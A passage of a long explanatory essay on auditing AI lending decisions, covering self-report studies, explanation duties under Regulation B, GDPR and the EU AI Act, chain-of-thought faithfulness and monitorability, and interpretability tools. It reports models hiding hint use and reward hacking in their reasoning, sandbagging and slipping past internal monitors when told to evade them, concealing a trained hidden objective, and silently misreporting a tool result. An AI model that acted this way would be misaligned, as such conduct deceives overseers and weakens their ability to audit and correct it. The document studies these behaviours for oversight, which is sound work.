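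Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, report better results from a different design. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character's options differed in five respects, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers gave each respect a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 example choices per character but never the weights.

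The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to infer each model's actual weights. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported and actual weights.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
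| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' near-zero scores rule out common sense as an explanation, since a model that only guessed what flat buyers like would have done no better. Training on accurate reports also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The best comparable figure for people is about 0.80.

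These correlations should not be compared directly with Matton's, because the studies measured different things. Matton and colleagues looked at which factors a model mentioned when it explained an answer, and the model was free to leave some out. Plunkett and colleagues asked about each attribute and discarded replies that omitted any. Their attributes were also mostly harmless. A model may report how much weight it gives to ceiling height more readily than how much it gives to gender, but their experiment did not test this.

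The main limit of the favourable result for an auditor is that the models described how they would generally weigh attributes in one kind of choice, not why they had made a past decision about a particular person. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examined their own workings or had learned the right description along with the preferences. A correlation of 0.75 over 500 attributes is also compatible with serious mistakes about individual attributes.

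It seems reasonable to ask a lending agent how heavily it weighs postcodes and to use the reply as a lead. Naming the factor in the question at least prevents the agent from leaving it out. The lender would still have to check the reply against the agent's choices on many test applications. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for current ones. Experiments on the reasoning that newer models write out before answering raise a related question about stated reasons.

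### Legal duties that depend on factors

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Its official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender cannot reply only that she fell short of the required score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

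The applicant with a missed payment and high debt could therefore get the same accurate notice from either lender described earlier. She would learn what the lender considered but not whether paying off her debt would help.

The commentary also lets a lender with a points system choose the baseline. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If all applicants average 35 and 20, her largest shortfall is in income. If those near the pass mark average 25 and 22, her largest shortfall is in length of residence. Both comparisons are lawful, but they put different reasons at the top of the notice. In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, but none to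 the duty to give reasons.

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the result. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can request meaningful information about "the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

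The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but handing over a complex formula would not be enough. She could not work out the effect of different data from scores of 0.5 and 0.5, because they fit both a rule under which paying off the debt helps and one under which it doesn't. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

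Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the decision's main elements and the system's role in it, but the article does not require a list of weights or a counterfactual test. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

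The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed logging duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so a refused applicant may not be able to rely on it yet. The data protection rule, by contrast, has applied since 2018.

### Making a factor list better evidence

The most useful addition to a factor list is a set of test results. For the applicant with two flaws, the lender could record that its system still refused her with only the missed payment or only the high debt removed, and approved her with both removed. These three reruns would show that either flaw alone was enough for refusal in her case. For an agent, each test would need several runs.

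The lender should also state what it changed along with each factor. Lowering the debt figure alone tests whether the model uses that figure. But paying off the debt might also change the applicant's savings and credit score, so a test would have to adjust all three together to show whether paying it off would get her the loan.

A lender that prefers to publish scores can add one for each pair of factors. A simple measure of how two flaws interact is

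*v*(both) − *v*(missed payment) − *v*(high debt) + *v*(neither)

With the baseline of no flaws, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under the either-flaw rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under the rule that requires both. A negative figure means the flaws duplicate each other, and a positive one means they count for more together than separately. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, so the lender would have to report only the largest figures, and rules involving three or more factors could still go unnoticed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes a related approach. Its model learns groups of inputs and gives credit to each group, which avoids dividing credit between inputs that matter only in combination.

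The other option is to use a model that people can read. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Anyone who reads "refuse only if the applicant has both a missed payment and high debt" can tell what the lender considered and what would change the decision, though not why the lender chose the rule. Simple models may be less accurate on large, complicated datasets, so a lender should measure how much accuracy it would lose before ruling them out.

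A language model is far too complex to read in this way, but a lender need not let one make the final decision. The lender could use an agent to collect an applicant's documents and extract a few facts, such as her income and missed payments, then apply a published rule to those facts. The record of the final step would then list exactly the factors the rule used. The auditor would still have to test the extraction, because an agent that recorded missed payments more readily for people from certain postcodes would let postcode affect the decision even though the rule did not use it.

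## Do a system's written reasons match what moved it?

Suppose a branch manager adds the note "I'd turn this one down" to a loan application. The bank's AI agent reads the file, works through the applicant's income and debts in its chain of thought, concludes that she owes too much, and refuses the loan. The note does not appear in the chain of thought. The bank offers the chain of thought as the explanation for the refusal, arguing that the agent wrote it before deciding and so could not have invented it afterwards.

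A language model produces each word from all the text before it, including its own working, so the steps about debt could have led to the refusal because they came first. But the manager's note was also part of that earlier text, and the model could have responded to it without mentioning it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers study this problem by planting a hint in a question and watching what the model does with it. The usual version has four steps:

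1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases to see whether the model acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = switches in which the model acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

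The first three steps are a counterfactual test, which identifies the hint as an operative reason. The fourth compares that reason with the one the system stated.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations argued for the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the ordering.

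Those models had not been specially trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two that had, using six kinds of hint on general academic and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

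Anthropic's researchers also looked at reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as copying a leaked answer instead of solving the problem. Models that learned in training to exploit hints in this way acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This is probably the most worrying result for an auditor, because a habit acquired in training can affect thousands of decisions.

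Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest faithfulness rate, at 89.9 per cent, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, at 39.7 per cent. A model's size predicted its rate poorly, but the kind of hint made a large difference.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
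| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The use of illicit information was acknowledged in the models' reasoning more often than reliance on an expert or on their own supposed earlier view. The branch manager's note most resembles the professor's opinion, which was missing from the reasoning nearly half the time. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers, in which the model's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If lending agents behave similarly, a note that steers an agent towards the right decision could be the hardest kind to find in its reasoning.

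These percentages depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Young's figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each answer relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, and a rate for the professor's opinion of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method and first by the second. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even one that dismisses her view, which may explain part of the gap. Young did not compare either method with human judgements.

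The experiment's design affects the rates as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance rather than because of the hint.

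In one of Young's comparisons, a rough keyword count found that the models referred to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though there is little reason for a reply to include the working when the task is to pick one option. Whatever the cause, a bank that kept only the replies would lose most of the acknowledgements of the hint.

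### Incomplete or misleading?

In the hint experiment, a model's written reasoning counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a network's computation. A model might leave out the hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly, and its account would then be incomplete but not false.

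They tested this by generating many chains of thought for the same question. Among *n* runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, suppose *c* acknowledge the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs acknowledges it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the model merely tends to be brief, more runs should eventually produce an acknowledgement. With the professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at 16 runs, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint came as metadata or as black squares beside an option, extra runs made little difference.

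The distinction between an incomplete account and a false one matters little to the refused applicant. If the manager's note changed the decision, an account that omits it misleads her either way. But the method could help an auditor. Suppose the bank reruns her application 20 times with the note included, and the agent refuses every time but mentions the note in two of the runs. An auditor who read one of those chains of thought at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a mention, and one who read ten would have a 76 per cent chance. The auditor could then rerun the application without the note to find out whether it mattered.

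That last step is still necessary because a mention of the hint can also mislead. A model may reach its answer independently and only then compare it with the hint.

### Editing a step

Another kind of experiment changes the written reasoning instead of the question. If the agent writes that debt repayments take 43 per cent of the applicant's income and refuses her for that reason, changing the figure there to 23 per cent should change its answer. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. According to Young, they cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, and found that how much the answer depended on the written steps varied considerably by task.

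Testing a chain of thought by editing it can give a different result from testing it with hints. Zaman and Srivastava took cases in which a hint had changed the answer but the chain of thought did not acknowledge it, and replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. In many of their settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. The chain of thought had therefore contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

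Both verdicts can be correct, because a hint can influence a decision through the written reasoning. The manager's note might lead the agent to count an unused overdraft as debt, and the inflated figure might cause the refusal. An auditor who edited the debt figure would see the decision change and could conclude that the reasoning was genuine. The reasoning would have caused the refusal, but it would omit why the agent counted the overdraft.

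Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the editing test to an agent running on GPT-4o. Another model rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

*φ* = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *a* is the original answer, *a*\* is the answer after the edit and *S* is their similarity. A score near zero means that contradicting the first step barely affected the answer. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers are sufficiently similar despite a sufficiently strong edit.

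| Type of question | Average *φ* | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edited first step was a denial that humans cause climate change, but the agent still gave practically the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "theater" and that the decision comes from the model's stored knowledge.

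The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The agent regenerated every step after the edit, so it could notice and correct the false premise, and Khanzadeh says it often did. In those runs, the written reasoning may have worked as it should. A person who briefly accepted a false premise and then rejected it would also reach the original answer. Mathematics may have scored better partly because a wrong number is harder to spot than a denial of well-known science.

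The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Khanzadeh cites 500 queries but discusses an audit of 30 reasoning traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7 per cent. Even allowing for rounding, the three rates in the table require at least 40 traces. Khanzadeh gives no values for the two thresholds that define a violation, and draws conclusions about current agents in general after testing only one.

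An auditor could improve on this design by deleting everything after the edited step and asking for a decision immediately, so that the agent cannot correct the edit in writing first. The auditor should do the same with the original step for comparison. The edit should concern something that should matter under the bank's policy, such as the debt figure, because an answer that stays the same when an irrelevant step is changed or removed is not evidence of a problem.

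### Explanation and evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not, by itself, an explanation of a model's decision. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. Besides unacknowledged hints, they cite cases in which a model makes an error and then corrects it without saying so. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of the work outside the written reasoning.

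They worry that people rely on such text where mistakes could do serious harm. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign. If the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may spend time debugging the wrong fault.

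METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, accepts that chains of thought leave things out but disputes how much this matters for safety. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can react to a simple hint without writing anything down, but it needs the scratchpad for a task that takes several steps. If a harmful plan is complicated enough, parts of it should appear in the text.

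METR's researchers tested this with mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, so a model that solved one when given a clue had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 kinds of clue, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took some work. They measured each clue's difficulty by asking the model to interpret it without writing out any reasoning.

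The models' chains of thought often did not acknowledge the clue they were using, even when it was difficult. METR therefore also applied a looser standard, which a chain of thought meets if it acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not interpret without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. Emmons and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models must write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough.

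METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, without revealing whether there had been a clue. o3 identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used clues and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the others as not using them. It did almost as well on clues that the models could understand immediately.

That last result may not carry over to lending. METR's problems were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a valid derivation would have looked suspicious. A lending agent that follows the manager's note can usually find something in the file to justify a refusal, and its reasons would look like an ordinary argument about debt. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time.

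The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can offer useful insight, but want people to verify it before relying on it. METR also warns against taking chains of thought at face value. The evidence on both sides fits the view that chains of thought reveal simple influences poorly and complicated plans much better. Many improper reasons for a decision about a person, such as a postcode or a manager's opinion, are simple, so a chain of thought may not reveal them.

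### What an auditor needs from the text

A system's written reasoning is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that moved it, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour. In an example invented by METR, a model sees a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. This reasoning is unfaithful because the sum came from the clue rather than a dream, but a reader can still see that the model did not solve the problem it was given.

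| Auditor's question | What the auditor needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent refuse this applicant? | Faithfulness in this case | Change the stated factor and any suspected unstated one, then rerun |
| Does the refusal letter give her the real reason? | Faithfulness of the letter | Compare the letter with the results of the reruns |
| Do any of last month's decisions involve a plan to hide an error? | Monitorability for concealment | See how many planted cases of concealment the reader catches |
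| Can the bank treat a clean chain of thought as reassurance? | Monitorability, with a known rate of missed cases | Measure that rate separately for each kind of misconduct |

Monitoring works best as a way to choose cases for closer examination. Suppose a bank's monitor performs as well as METR's, and 100 of the bank's 100,000 decisions involve concealment. The monitor would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 3,800 decisions that involved no concealment, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. The bank's staff would have far fewer decisions to read, but a flag alone would not justify disciplining anyone or correcting a decision.

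Reading a system's reasoning along with its log can still be far better than reading the log alone. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model for reward hacking while that model trained on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it had access to the model's chain of thought than when it had only the model's actions and outputs.

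Models differ in how much they disclose. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models trained to reason did considerably better than ordinary ones on some sensitive hints. When the hint claimed to come from an unethical source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the many cases where a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint, the study found that models also often failed to mention the hint. These omissions matter less to someone tracing a decision, because a hint that did not change the answer was not a reason for it.

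In December 2025, OpenAI presented measurements of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect known behaviour from a model's chain of thought. OpenAI has since released data and code from these tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and has added scores to its reports on older models, including o3 and GPT-5. An auditor can use such scores to compare models, but a bank would still have to test its own lending system for the misconduct it worries about.

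### How people explain their choices

People also often cannot report the causes of their own behaviour, according to evidence the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as quality. None mentioned the position, and almost all denied its influence when asked. The result closely resembles that of Turpin's experiment with the order of multiple-choice options.

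Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first choice-blindness experiments in 2005. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

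These studies give an auditor good reason not to treat a fluent, plausible explanation as proof of what caused a decision, whether it comes from a loan officer or a model. They do not show that people and models go wrong for the same reason. The participants were also explaining choices they had already made, whereas a model's chain of thought comes before its answer and can contribute to it. A bank should still rerun its agent's decision with the manager's note removed, even though people's explanations can also be wrong.

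### Training pressure

A chain of thought is most useful as evidence when the model has had no incentive to make it look good. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a grader that scores the model's work. Suppose the grader of a lending model can read its reasoning and deducts points whenever the model mentions a postcode. The model could raise its score by the same amount whether it stopped using postcodes or kept using them without mentioning them.

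OpenAI says it has shown that models can learn to hide their reasoning this way, so it has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought. The grader can still score the final answer or action.

The policy is hard to follow in practice. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

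Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, largely agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but its reviewer described damage that the tests could miss. The affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those runs, and the grader had marked it down only then. The penalty would have applied to just 15 in every million training runs, yet large-scale training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning that goal. Its monitorability score and the rest of its reasoning would look the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3 per cent.

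Even in that scenario, Redwood expects that a monitor would probably still catch the model when it reasoned about taking a harmful action. The lost evidence would be about the model's goals. An auditor could therefore rely on the same text more confidently to stop damage than to establish intent.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders does not remove all the pressure on it. Redwood points out that training on final outputs can also change how a model reasons, and that a new model may inherit an older one's habits if developers train it on the older model's text. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. In one run, the model was penalised for straying too far from the text it would have produced before training. That model did not faithfully disclose its cheating in its reasoning, while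 the model trained without the penalty was open about it. The comparison involves only two runs, but it suggests that a technical setting with no obvious connection to honesty can affect what an auditor reads.

Proposals for improving faithfulness have the same problem. Khanzadeh suggests rewarding models for high *φ* scores, but a model could earn that reward by changing its answer whenever someone altered a step, even if it had detected that the altered step was false. Zaman and Srivastava warn that optimising models to mention hints may make them do so without describing their reasoning any more accurately.

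Outside auditors are unlikely to discover from the text alone that training put pressure on a system's written reasoning. Even Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, in the earlier *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A bank that plans to rely on an agent's written reasoning should ask the supplier whether any part of training scored that reasoning, and how the supplier checked.

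### Newer models

In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Part of the evidence was that their architectures did not allow long chains of serial reasoning without writing.

A model might also learn to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, found that openly available models were poor at following instructions about the content or style of their reasoning. A small amount of training made them somewhat better at it, including on a different set of tests, though they still failed most of the time. This suggests that training could easily weaken the protection that their lack of control provides, although the note does not show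 that the trained models were harder to monitor.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

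OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations. This decline matters to auditors even if the model behaves better overall, because they most need its written reasoning in the rare cases where it misbehaves. OpenAI says the results reinforce the need for ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

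Changes in design could weaken this evidence further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes its next word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models no longer needed to write their reasoning in a form people could read. The experts were not necessarily concerned that the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a bank that upgrades its lending agent has to repeat its own tests, because the new model's chain of thought may look just like the old model's but reveal less.

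## Can an auditor read reasons from inside the model?

The branch manager's note could lead an agent to refuse a loan without appearing anywhere in its written reasoning. But the note can only affect the decision by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An auditor who could interpret those numbers might find the note's influence.

Each layer, or processing stage, of the network produces a separate activation for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. A bank that rents its model usually receives only text, not activations, so the supplier would have to run the analysis or give the auditor access to the model.

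The table lists four tools for interpreting activations. An auditor can check each by intervention, which means changing the activations while the model runs and seeing what happens to the answer.

| Tool | What it gives the auditor | How to check it by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen concept | Weaken the concept in the activations and see whether the decision changes |
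| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, each with a label | Switch a feature off or on |
| Attribution graph | A map of how features contributed to each other and to the answer | Replace a feature and see whether the answer changes as the map predicts |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description of one activation in ordinary English | Edit the description, convert both versions to activations and apply the difference |

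### Probes, features and graphs

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. To build one for the manager's note, an auditor could collect activations from several hundred applications with a note recommending refusal and several hundred without one, then find the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the activation resembles those from files with a note. But the model may have read the note and then ignored it, and the probe would still give a high score.

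The auditor can test for influence by subtracting a multiple of *w* from the activation while the model processes the application, a technique called steering. If this turns most refusals into approvals, and subtracting a random vector of the same size does not, the note probably affected the decision.

A probe can find only the concept that the auditor thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list to start from. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

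*h* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … , with nearly all the *a*'s equal to zero

Each direction *d* is a feature, and *a* is how active it is. Somebody then labels each feature after reading the passages in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so nothing guarantees that the features will make sense to a reader. A label can also describe something that only correlates with what the feature does. For example, a feature labelled "advice to refuse" might respond to any informal remark in a file.

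An attribution graph connects features into a path from input to answer. In the example Šekrst and Geld use, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test the graph, they replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the graph was correct.

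This kind of evidence takes a lot of work for each prompt. The researchers had to train a more readable substitute for part of the model to draw the graph, and the features belong to the substitute. The original model gave the answer "Sacramento", which is some evidence that the substitute had captured a real step.

### The 2025 auditing game

An auditing game tests such tools on a model whose reasons somebody already knows. One team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which the hidden objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a separate AI system that imitates human judgement to rate a chatbot's replies during training.

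The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. Since the behaviours had nothing in common except the supposed high scores, the researchers could be confident of the reason behind them. They also trained the model never to admit this reason.

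Four teams investigated without knowing how the model had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team received no training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, and the team without training data failed.

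The teams had several kinds of evidence:

- In ordinary conversation, the model showed many oddities, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe.
- When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- When they wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.
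- Features from a sparse autoencoder linked the odd behaviours to training documents about errors in reward models.
- Those documents, once found, led to the full list of 52, either directly or by prompting teams to ask the model what it knew about such errors.

The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the active sparse autoencoder features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents just as effectively without looking inside the model, by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

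The features did better when the audit started from one strange output. Searching the training data with an omelette recipe that contained chocolate returned more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they had caused the model to add chocolate. Such evidence is much closer to what an auditor of a single decision needs.

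Success in the game therefore seems to have come mostly from training data, with behaviour supplying clues and interpretability helping teams find the right documents quickly. The comparison covers only four teams, which differed in their access to the model as well as to the data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from it, partly because there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

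### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool whose output needs no labels. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under investigation. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an activation *h* from the original model, at one token and one layer.
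2. Insert it into the first copy, the verbaliser, where the representation of a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an activation *ĥ*.
4. Measure the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make it small.

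The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means a perfect rebuild, and 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than guessing the same value every time. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Exact copies of the original model wrote nonsense at first, because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions before the main training, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then limited how far the verbaliser's writing could move from the style of the descriptions.

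In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the next activation suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. When this steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering fully succeeded only about half the time.

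Another check came closer to testing a reason. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. The model gave many more odd numbers. A random change had less effect.

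Šekrst and Geld object that this does not establish a belief, because the altered activation might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs. Their objection is fair, but an auditor looking for an operative reason needs only the causal link. The result was also fragile, which is a more practical worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and that the behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

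The tools can also support each other. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An execution trace would show the mismatch but not its cause. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

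### The game with and without an NLA

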